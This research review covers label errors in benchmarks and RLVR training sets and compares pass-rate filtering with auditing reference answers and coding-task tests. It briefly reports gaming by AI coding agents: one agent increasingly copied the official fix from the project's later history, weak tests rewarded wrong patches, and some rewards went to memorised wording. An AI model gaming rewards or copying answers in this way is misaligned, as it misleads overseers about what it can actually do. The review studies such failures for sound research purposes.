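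This held whether Guo added more classifiers or gave one classifier more views of each image. Similarly, as a developer samples more answers to each question, fewer questions remain unsolved, and a larger share of those should have a wrong reference answer.

A screen for hard images therefore works much like a detector of label errors. Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the label, a common way to find label errors. When Guo took as many of the lowest-ranked images as the screen had kept, 58% were mislabelled, and 77% were images that the screen had also kept. Only 11% of the images that passed the strictest screen were what the builder of a hard test wants, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could identify.

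The pattern was even stronger on two other image sets. On ImageNet-V2, a later replication of the validation set, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed were mislabelled, compared with the 46% that Guo's fitted curve predicted. On CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of labels are wrong, the strictest screens kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those were mislabelled.

Restricting the possible answers lowered the share of mislabelled images among those that survived the screen. When Guo imitated the screen behind the ImageNet-A benchmark, in which the model chooses among only 200 classes, 24% of the surviving images were mislabelled instead of the predicted 60%. Multiple-choice questions may have a similar problem. If the true answer isn't among the options, a model has to pick another and will sometimes match the incorrect reference answer.

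### Two models with the same rejected answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSICS*, found far fewer errors among the answers they checked. Their benchmark contains open-ended problems from doctoral qualifying exams, many with several reference answers. They first had AI agents check every problem. One agent solved it without seeing the reference answers, a second compared the results and corrected errors it could confirm with its own derivation, and a third reviewed the outcome. The agents corrected reference answers in 245 of the 1,034 problems eventually released. In one, an arithmetic error had given 9.2 × 10³ volts instead of 9.1 × 10³.

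After that audit, they looked for remaining errors with an agreement filter, using two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. An automatic judge rejected both models' answers in 301 cases, and in 168 of those the models had given the same answer. The agents checked 157 of the 168 and proposed eight errors. A second verifier confirmed six, only 3.8% of the cases checked.

The two models agreed in 56% of the cases where both were marked wrong. The earlier calculations suggested that models would agree on a wrong answer less often on open questions like these than on multiple-choice ones, but a contradicting answer from a second, related model was still weak evidence that a reference was wrong. Some of the 151 unconfirmed cases may not be mistakes by the models, because the judge may have rejected an equivalent answer, and the agents kept the original reference whenever the dispute was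 about a convention or an approximation.

Despite the low yield, some reference answers were still wrong. Zhao and colleagues later reviewed the answers that none of the five leading models had matched, and removed 75 of the remaining 1,109 problems. In 27 of these the reference answer was wrong, in another 27 the question or answer was ambiguous, and most of the rest had a defective question or an answer that was hard to grade. They don't report how many answers they reviewed, so the yield of this second screen is unknown.

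### Multiple-choice questions

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* ran seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and flagged 140 questions, mostly because the models' answers differed from the answer key.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy of the seven models | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 95.1% | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 88.3% | 4 of 198 (2.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
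| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 49 of 500 (9.8%) |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 66 of 500 (13.2%) |

Flags become more common as accuracy falls. Wrong reference answers would also lower measured accuracy, but wrong answers on 13% of questions could explain only a small part of the drop on MedXpertQA. Most of its flags are more likely to come from mistakes that the models share.

The researchers checked three of the GPQA questions by hand. Item 17 probably has a wrong key, and it was one of only two GPQA questions on which all seven models chose the same option over the keyed answer. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Three questions are too few to estimate how common such problems are, but each had an oddity that a person would want to know about before training on it.

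*IslamicTurathBench* (2026) is a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition with both multiple-choice and open questions. Automated signals from a trial run flagged 462 of its questions, and experts confirmed and corrected problems in 112 of them (24%). They changed the reference answer in 78 cases. Many of the other corrections were to incorrect options that were implausible, ambiguous or gave the answer away.

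In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) used statistics to try to separate hard questions from faulty ones. Professors wrote 1,500 three-option questions on graduate mathematics, and eight models answered them. For each question, Raimondi and colleagues computed the share of models that were wrong and, among those, the share that chose the same wrong option. They also calculated the probability that at least that many models would be wrong by chance, given each model's overall accuracy, and flagged questions where it was below 1%.

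This test flags a question when at least five of the eight models miss it. The models average about 85% accuracy, so chance alone would flag only four or five of the 1,500 questions. But this calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard and that the models err independently. Four of the models belong to the Qwen family, so if they share a mistake, only one more model has to miss the question to trigger a flag. Agreement on the same wrong option adds little evidence, because each question has only two wrong options. Four models choosing between those two options at random would all pick the same one an eighth of the time.

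The professors reviewed every flagged question and corrected or removed the faulty ones. They did not publish how many questions were flagged or how many errors they found, so readers cannot tell from their account how well the test worked.

### Mathematics questions used for training

Many of the contradictions between models and reference answers in a mathematics set come from verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that found 38.5% were correct. The verifier had usually rejected these because it could not handle their language, format or notation. Gupta and Joshi also report a verifier that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. A developer who doesn't fix such problems before the audit will spend much of it on questions whose reference answers are correct.

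GSM8K, the best-known school mathematics set, has few errors. *KisMATH* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K test questions, in which the researchers looked at cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the reference answer. They found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions, together about 2% of the sample. They don't report how often o3 was wrong in these disagreements.

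Synthetic questions are flawed much more often. NuminaMath, a source for many training sets, includes about 290,000 problems that a model generated from existing competition and textbook-style questions. *Heimdall* (2025) trained a model to judge solutions and applied it eight times to each problem in a synthetic set from NuminaMath. The model rejected nearly half of the problems with high confidence. The researchers then read ten problems chosen at random from those it had rejected all eight times, and judged all ten rejections correct. With a sample this small, the true share of correct rejections in that group could still be as low as 74%. NuminaMath's maintainers had separately found that the synthetic problems slightly lowered performance, and they planned to remove them.

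In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) partially checked two popular RLVR datasets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, while using them to build a benchmark of very hard questions. They first removed questions with answers that are difficult to verify, which left 34,515. They kept those that a 7B model failed in all sixteen attempts and took a random sample. They then discarded every question for which neither o4-mini-high nor GPT-5-Mini, two stronger OpenAI models, reproduced the reference answer in two attempts.

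Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't report how many questions this step removed. That number would have given only an upper estimate of the error rate for never-solved questions, because it would include questions that were too hard for the stronger models. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the whole of DAPO-Math-17K, DeepScaleR or *Big-Math*.

Such an audit would be useful beyond a single set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million training questions to 20 sources. Most public sets are variants of the same material, so a wrong answer in one source can reappear in many of them. Comparing the copies is also a way to check answers without a model. If two sets give different answers to the same question, at least one answer is wrong, incomplete or in another format. Huang and colleagues include the share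 of questions with consistent answers in their quality score for each set.

### Software tasks that models keep failing

OpenAI has twice audited the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an evaluation set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound. In 2026 it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these 138 tasks to be seriously flawed.

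One flawed task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not review the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, judged the benchmark's overall error rate to be relatively low. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's judgment covered all the tasks and OpenAI's 59.4% covers only those it reviewed.

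OpenAI had recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the set's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process confirmed 200 of the flags, or 70%. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged it before seeing the filter's analysis. They confirmed 249, or 87%.

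The engineers and the agents differed most on how often overly weak tests were a task's main problem. The engineers put it at 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents at 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that roughly 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

### Why the yields differ so much

| Items | Models | Reason for the flag | Who checked | Share that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 66 classifiers | All failed | Annotators who relabelled every image | 61% |
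| PHYSICS answers | Two Qwen models | Same rejected answer | AI agents | 3.8% |
| GPQA questions | Seven reasoning models | Disagreement with the key, or manual review | Researchers | 1 of 3 |
| IslamicTurathBench questions | Several | Automated signals | Subject experts | 24% |
| NuminaMath synthetic problems | Heimdall | Rejected eight times out of eight | Researchers | 10 of 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks | o3 | Not solved consistently | At least six engineers per task | 59% |
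| SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Automated filter | Signs of a faulty task | Five engineers per task | 87% |

Much of the difference comes from how many errors each set contained. After the first audit of PHYSICS, at least 33 of about 2,800 reference answers were still wrong, or 1.2%. On ImageNet, the strictest screen flagged mislabelled images about 12 times as often as correctly labelled ones. If the same screen were applied to a set with 1.2% errors, about 13% of the items it flagged would be wrong, by the Bayes calculation given earlier, compared with 61% on ImageNet. An agreement filter is therefore most useful on a set that nobody has checked. Such sets can contain many errors. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that experts who reviewed every item in two collections of optimisation problems found errors in 50% of one and 41% of the other. They went through each collection four times, and the review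 took a month.

Guo's study also shows this effect with language models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether ImageNet labels were wrong, and Guo counted a flag only if both agreed. On random images, where 11% of labels were wrong, 68% of the flags were correct. On images that other models had failed, where half the labels were wrong, 86% were correct. The two models mistakenly flagged about 11% of the correctly labelled images in the second group, compared with 3% in the random sample, but a larger share of their flags was still correct because the group had so many more wrong labels.

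Model strength also matters, and it explains why the yield on CIFAR-10 was high even though so few labels were wrong. The best CIFAR-10 classifier misses only 0.8% of the test images, whereas the smaller of the two Qwen models in PHYSICS failed a quarter of the problems without figures. In the strictest CIFAR-10 screen, 7 of roughly 80 mislabelled images survived and only 6 of more than 9,900 correct ones, so a mislabelled image was more than 100 times as likely to survive. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found a similar result in proof grading, where most of the proofs accepted by human graders but rejected by GPT-5-mini or a stronger model did contain critical errors.

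The two Qwen models are also closely related, which probably made their agreement less informative. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the check with an unrelated pair, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

A wrong answer shared by several models should be stronger evidence of a bad reference answer than failure alone, because models that fail a hard question for different reasons usually give different answers. These audits can't confirm this. The rule that required a shared answer had the lowest yield, but only that rule was applied to a set that agents had just cleaned. A fair test would apply both rules to the same questions. Requiring a shared answer will also miss many ambiguous questions, because models interpret them differently. In the final review of PHYSICS, ambiguous questions and answers were as common as wrong reference answers.

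The yield also depends on what the checkers count as an error. OpenAI's engineers counted vague descriptions and overly strict tests, while the agents in PHYSICS corrected an answer only if they could prove it wrong. A developer can use the broader definition to decide whether to drop a question, but needs proof that the reference answer is wrong before overwriting it.

### Errors that models do not contradict

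Most of these audits covered only items that models had failed or disputed. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrected a benchmark of questions about long documents, reviewed questions that one system had answered confidently without getting credit. It states that the error rate of the whole benchmark is still unmeasured. On about 95 further questions, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the review could not prove the key wrong and left it unchanged.

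Annotators relabelled every image in ImageNet, which gives an idea of how many errors a search can miss if it checks only labels that models contradict. Checking the labels that one classifier contradicts misses about 37% of the mislabelled images, because the classifier reproduces their wrong labels. Checking only the labels that all 66 classifiers contradict misses about 79%, although this strictest screen flags the highest proportion of images that are actually mislabelled.

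*The Missing Primitive* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a strong language model. Experts reviewed 200 random problems from a verified version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark, and kept 182. Of these, 15 had a wrong official answer despite the earlier verification. After the experts corrected these answers, the strongest model's grade changed from wrong to right on 11 of the 15 problems, and never from right to wrong. Checking only the problems where this model disagreed with the official answer would therefore have found at least those 11 errors. However, the sample is small, and a model is less likely to have memorised mistakes in new expert questions than in old questions from the web.

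Memorisation can hide faulty coding tasks too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. If OpenAI had selected tasks for review by GPT-5.2's failures instead of o3's, it would probably have missed many of the flawed ones. Weak tests are also hard to find by looking at failures, because an incomplete fix passes them.

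Models trained on faulty answers are the least able to expose them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, where vague category definitions led to frequent, consistent labeling errors. Models trained on the collection learned to assign the wrong labels confidently, so the researchers concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. The overlap that Huang and colleagues found creates a similar risk in RLVR, because a reference model may already have trained on another copy of the same wrong answer.

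## Pass-rate filtering compared with checking the answers

A developer can drop the questions a model never solves, or check whether their reference answers are right. Zhang and colleagues tried both on the same tasks in a study of coding agents. They audited the tests of a public task collection, then trained models on the original, filtered and audited tasks. The audited tasks produced the better models. Filtering did not clearly improve the results, because most of the errors it removed had hardly affected training.

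### How the audit worked

The collection, SWE-Gym, contains 2,438 Python tasks from 11 open-source projects, according to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). In each task, an agent gets a copy of the project and an issue describing a bug or missing feature, then writes a patch. Hidden tests serve as the reference answer. The patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

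Zhang and colleagues used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to audit 2,265 tasks. Both models read the assertions (the individual checks within a test) that fail on the original code and should pass after a fix, and flagged any that might reject a correct fix. Neither model was given the policy's pass rates, so those could not influence the flags.

To check a flag, a coding agent had to write an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the project's own fix in the disputed detail, and then run the tests on it. The researchers recorded an error only if the tests rejected this fix and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. For 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model also reviewed the other's fix and the two debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

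Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. In about half of these, a test checked behaviour not requested in the issue. Other tests required an interface the issue doesn't specify, an exact piece of text, or an arbitrary design choice.

Running the tests proves that they reject a particular fix, but not that the fix is correct, so two of the researchers judged 105 items without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of 45 flagged assertions, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code determines what the test requires. These 33 included all eight from never-solved tasks in the sample, but only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks (68%). Of 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher objected to three and the other to one.

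As another check, the researchers repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and accepted 184 of 588 repairs. On repaired tasks, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 in eight attempts, while remeasuring unchanged tasks showed no rise. One task's test required a specific error message that the issue didn't give. Once the issue included the message, the model's successes rose from zero to seven in eight attempts. But some repairs may also have made the task easier. One had to name the function that the test calls, which told the agent where to make the fix.

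### Where the errors are, and which ones affect training

Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 original tasks for training and measured each task's difficulty with eight attempts by the policy, Qwen3.5-9B. They left out tasks that the policy solved every time, so their experiment doesn't test whether removing easy tasks helps. The table counts a task as flawed if it has a test that rejects correct fixes, and it adds up the groups from three training runs.

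| Policy's result before training | Tasks | Flawed tasks | Groups from flawed tasks that carry gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 77 | 57 (74%) | 21 |
| Sometimes solved | 435 | 85 (20%) | 461 |

Human annotators from an earlier project had flagged similar problems in 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved tasks. The 20% figure may be somewhat too high. If only 68% of those verdicts are right, as in the human check, the true figure is about 13%, which is also the share that both models confirmed. Either way, the gap between never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks remains large.

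As in Guo's image study, tasks that the model failed more times were more likely to be flawed. The researchers gave the model sixteen more attempts, with a larger budget, at each task it had never solved. Of the tasks it still didn't solve, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once.

Dropping never-solved tasks removes 57 of the 142 flawed tasks, or 40%. But those 57 tasks mostly wasted rollouts, as inactive wrong answers do in mathematics, and produced only 4% of the flawed groups that contributed a gradient. The 85 flawed tasks that the filter keeps produced about a fifth of all groups that contributed a gradient.

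To keep the filtered set at 512 tasks, the researchers replaced the 77 tasks the policy never solved with others it sometimes solved. Twelve of the replacements were also flawed, which raised the number of flawed tasks the policy could sometimes solve from 85 to 97. The share of groups without any success fell from 20.7% to 8.3%, but flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of the groups that produced a gradient.

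This comparison understates how many rollouts a filter can save. Never-solved tasks made up 54% of the pool, but the researchers limited them to 15% of the original set they drew from it. Filtering the whole pool would remove about four in five flawed tasks, but 18% of the remaining tasks would be flawed. A higher minimum pass rate would leave a smaller share of flawed tasks, because they become less common as pass rates rise, but the researchers didn't train on a set filtered that way.

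A flawed task can produce a gradient without misleading the policy, since the failed patches may really be wrong. To check this, Zhang and colleagues disabled the flagged assertions and reran the tests on failed patches. They could do this fully for 20 of the 85 sometimes-solved flawed tasks. On those 20 tasks, 30% of the failed patches now passed, and 26 of the 49 groups that produced a gradient contained at least one such patch. If the other tasks are similar, about a tenth of all the groups that changed the policy included a patch penalised only because of a flagged assertion.

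### A reward for guessing the wording of a warning

In one flawed task, from the pandas data library, the issue is a request to discourage users from passing JSON text directly to the function `read_json`. The issue doesn't specify the warning, but the hidden test requires the exact two sentences that the pandas developers later wrote.

In one training group, all eight patches added a warning. Two reproduced the official wording and passed. Four others failed only the test that checked the wording, and the remaining two had other failures as well. The group's mean reward was 0.25, so each passing patch was 0.75 above the mean and each of the other six 0.25 below it. The update therefore favoured the official wording over other warnings that did what the issue asked.

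Across six such groups, eight patches earned the reward and fifteen others failed only this test. Eleven of the fifteen passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording. The policy may have memorized the sentences from the public pandas code, in which case training rewarded recall.

The untrained model solved this task in two of eight attempts, so even a filter that keeps only pass rates of 20 to 80% would keep it. A flawed task can mislead the policy even if the policy never solved it before training. In one such task, the issue describes a change to one function, but a test also requires the change in a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Thirty of 40 patches failed only that test. Only one patch changed the second function, and it was the only one to earn a reward, so training rewarded doing more than the issue described. A pass-rate filter would have removed this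 task, but most of its groups produced no gradient anyway.

### Training on original, filtered and audited tasks

All the training sets had 512 tasks, and the audited set matched the original in measured difficulty. The researchers trained the model on each set three times. From each run, they chose the checkpoint that did best on 100 separate tasks, then tested it on two benchmarks that share no projects with the training data. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the task, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The average gain is in percentage points over the untrained model.

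| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain | Mean training reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | | |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | +1.4 ± 0.9 | 52.1 |
| Filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | +0.9 ± 2.5 | 60.6 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | +3.9 ± 1.2 | 57.8 |
| Audited, stricter tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | +4.5 ± 2.2 | about 54 |

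The audited set beat the original by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The results of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but on the average of the two, every audited run gained more than every original run. If the audit made no difference, this complete a separation would happen by chance one time in twenty.

The evidence against the filter is weaker because it depends largely on one filtered run, which ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set, so the filter may help a little. The best filtered run was also only about a tenth of a point behind the worst audited run.

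The gap between models trained on the original and audited sets appeared late in training. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, models trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on the audited set ended at 53.0%. Choosing an early checkpoint therefore hid some of the harm from the original set, which left models about five points behind at the last checkpoint.

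Zhang and colleagues can't tell which effect of the audit produced the gain. The audit removed tasks that reject correct fixes, but it also kept never-solved tasks that the policy could learn to solve. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups with gradient in the audited set, 2.6% in the original set and none in the filtered set. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of repair.

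Tasks matched by pass rate may also differ in difficulty. A flawed test lowers a task's pass rate, so a sound task that the model solves three times in eight is probably harder than a flawed one with the same result. Replacing only the flawed tasks in the filtered set with sound ones would have isolated the effect of wrong rewards.

### Why a higher training reward can be misleading

Training on the filtered set gave the highest reward but no benefit on the benchmarks. Its tasks were easier for the policy, so more attempts earned a reward. The original set had the lowest training reward, partly because flawed tests rejected correct patches. The difference in training reward between the original and audited sets shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.0 when only the 314 tasks they share are counted.

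The stricter tests changed the reward for another reason, to catch false positives (wrong patches that pass). Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks, at least 26% were wrong, and the researchers could not settle another 37%. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models rejected it and a script showed that it broke behaviour that the project's own fix preserved. False positives made up 19 to 36% of passing patches at every pass rate, so no pass-rate filter would avoid them.

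The researchers turned the scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks. The tests caught a quarter of the false positives in a sample from training, and the reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points. (The "about 54" in the table assumes no change on the other tasks.) To find out whether the policy had changed, they also applied the new tests to patches from the ordinary audited runs, and the reward fell by about as much. Training with the stricter tests made the policy pass them only 0.4 points more often in one run and 1.8 in another.

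The stricter tests made no clear difference to benchmark scores. Training with them led on SWE-bench Pro because of one run that scored 61.6%. The other two runs averaged 55.3%, below the result for the ordinary audited set. The benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so their scores can't show whether the policy now writes fewer wrong ones.

### Other coding studies that check tasks

A larger experiment found a clearer benefit from stricter tests. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check with the project's own fix, had a Qwen model write alternative patches, and scored these with the training tests. By this method, the tests accepted a wrong patch in 30.0% of tasks and rejected a correct one in 17.6%. One task was to fix a function for inverting images that failed on pure black-and-white pictures. Its test called the function but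 didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the picture unchanged earned the full reward.

They then strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks that had accepted wrong patches, and trained a 4B model on the same tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the one trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. But by step 250, the share of training tasks solved in all eight attempts was lower with the new tests (29.0%) than with the old (40.9%), so anyone judging the two runs by their training pass rates would have chosen the weaker tests.

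Zhang and colleagues may have missed such an effect because they added tests to only about a quarter of their tasks. Their tests also catch only patches that break existing behaviour, while Liu and colleagues also covered incomplete fixes. However, Liu and colleagues' result comes from one run per setting, though the gap they found is larger than the roughly two-point difference between their repeated runs.

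Liu and colleagues also kept the 7,500 tasks that passed their audit, rewriting the issue in 1,233 of them. A model trained on these tasks beat one trained on 7,500 mostly rejected tasks at all five checkpoints they compared. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of an audit, because an ordinary unaudited set would contain many more sound tasks than the set of mostly rejected tasks.

Their result for pass-rate filtering agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues. In a separate experiment, they dropped tasks that the policy failed in all eight rollouts three times in a row. This rule saved rollouts, but the average score was 53.2% with it and 53.9% without it, a difference within the noise.

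Liu and colleagues found a possible drawback to dropping easy tasks. Their system dropped a task as soon as the policy solved it in all eight attempts. The 4B model still solved about 95% of a sample of dropped tasks at step 350, but only 85% at step 500. A 9B model showed no clear decline. Without a run that kept the easy tasks, we can't tell whether dropping them caused the 4B model's decline. The decline wouldn't have shown up in the training reward, because the system counted every dropped task as solved.

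A pass rate can also be high because the agent copies the answer. In one 9B run, the agent could still access the project's later history, which contains the official fix. The share of rollouts that looked at this history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. A pass-rate filter could then drop a task as too easy even though the model had never learned to solve it.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used an agent to judge whether each task has a clear description and tests that match it. Judging the match was harder than judging clarity. With the best settings, the agent reached 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels. It found low-quality tasks much more often among those that a model never solved. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and gave similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

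The Qwen Team doesn't report matching the training sets for difficulty. Since many of the rejected tasks were never solved, the gain may come partly from wasting fewer rollouts. Zhang and colleagues' results on matched sets are better evidence that correct rewards themselves matter.

### How far this applies to mathematics

A patch that passes an arbitrary test can still be a correct fix, as the two rewarded pandas patches appear to be. In short-answer mathematics, however, a response that matches a wrong reference answer is always wrong, so each such match should do more harm than a typical flawed coding group.

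But matches may be less common in mathematics than in code. A coding agent can often meet an unstated requirement by chance, for example by choosing the expected one of two error types, while a mathematics model has to arrive at one particular wrong number. If it almost never does, dropping never-solved questions removes most of the mislabelled ones, and the rest rarely affect training. Checking the answers would then help less than it did for code.

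Nobody seems to have measured how often a policy reproduces the mistakes already present in the answer key of a mathematics training set. Yang and colleagues used errors they had added themselves, and Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model had already produced and was likely to repeat.

The closest parallel to the pandas warning is a verifier that requires a particular format. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list several examples: a verifier may read only one answer when both 5 and 13 are valid, reject "5, 3, 4" because the key lists the same numbers in another order, or reject a correct boxed number that doesn't follow the word "Answer". A policy will meet such requirements in only some rollouts, so the question looks moderately hard, passes the filter and trains the policy on format.

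### What an audit costs

The audit of SWE-Gym cost at least $1.30 per task in language-model use, or about $2,900 for all 2,265 tasks, without counting some of the GPT runs. Measuring pass rates on the same tasks with eight rollouts each takes 18,120 rollouts. A training run in this study used 10,240 rollouts and 168 to 401 GPU-hours. At that rate, and at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, measuring the pass rates would cost up to about $600 to $1,400. By this rough estimate, the audit cost at least two to five times as much as the filter.

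Pass rates apply to one model and become outdated as it learns, while a corrected test remains useful for later models. Zhang and colleagues published their verdicts and 1,087 audited tasks, so other developers can use them without repeating the audit.

A simpler audit may be enough. Claude's first reading of the tests, without running anything, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's did so on 95%. These figures somewhat overstate how reliable a first reading is, because a task passed without further checks if neither model saw a problem. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks chosen this way. A developer could also audit only the sometimes-solved tasks, which were fewer than half of the pool and contained nearly all the errors that affected training. But that would mean leaving out the sound never-solved tasks, which may have contributed to the gain.

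In mathematics, a first check of the answers takes almost no extra work, because a majority vote like the one in *Magistral* reuses the pass-rate filter's rollouts. For code, a person or model has to write another correct fix and run the tests on it.
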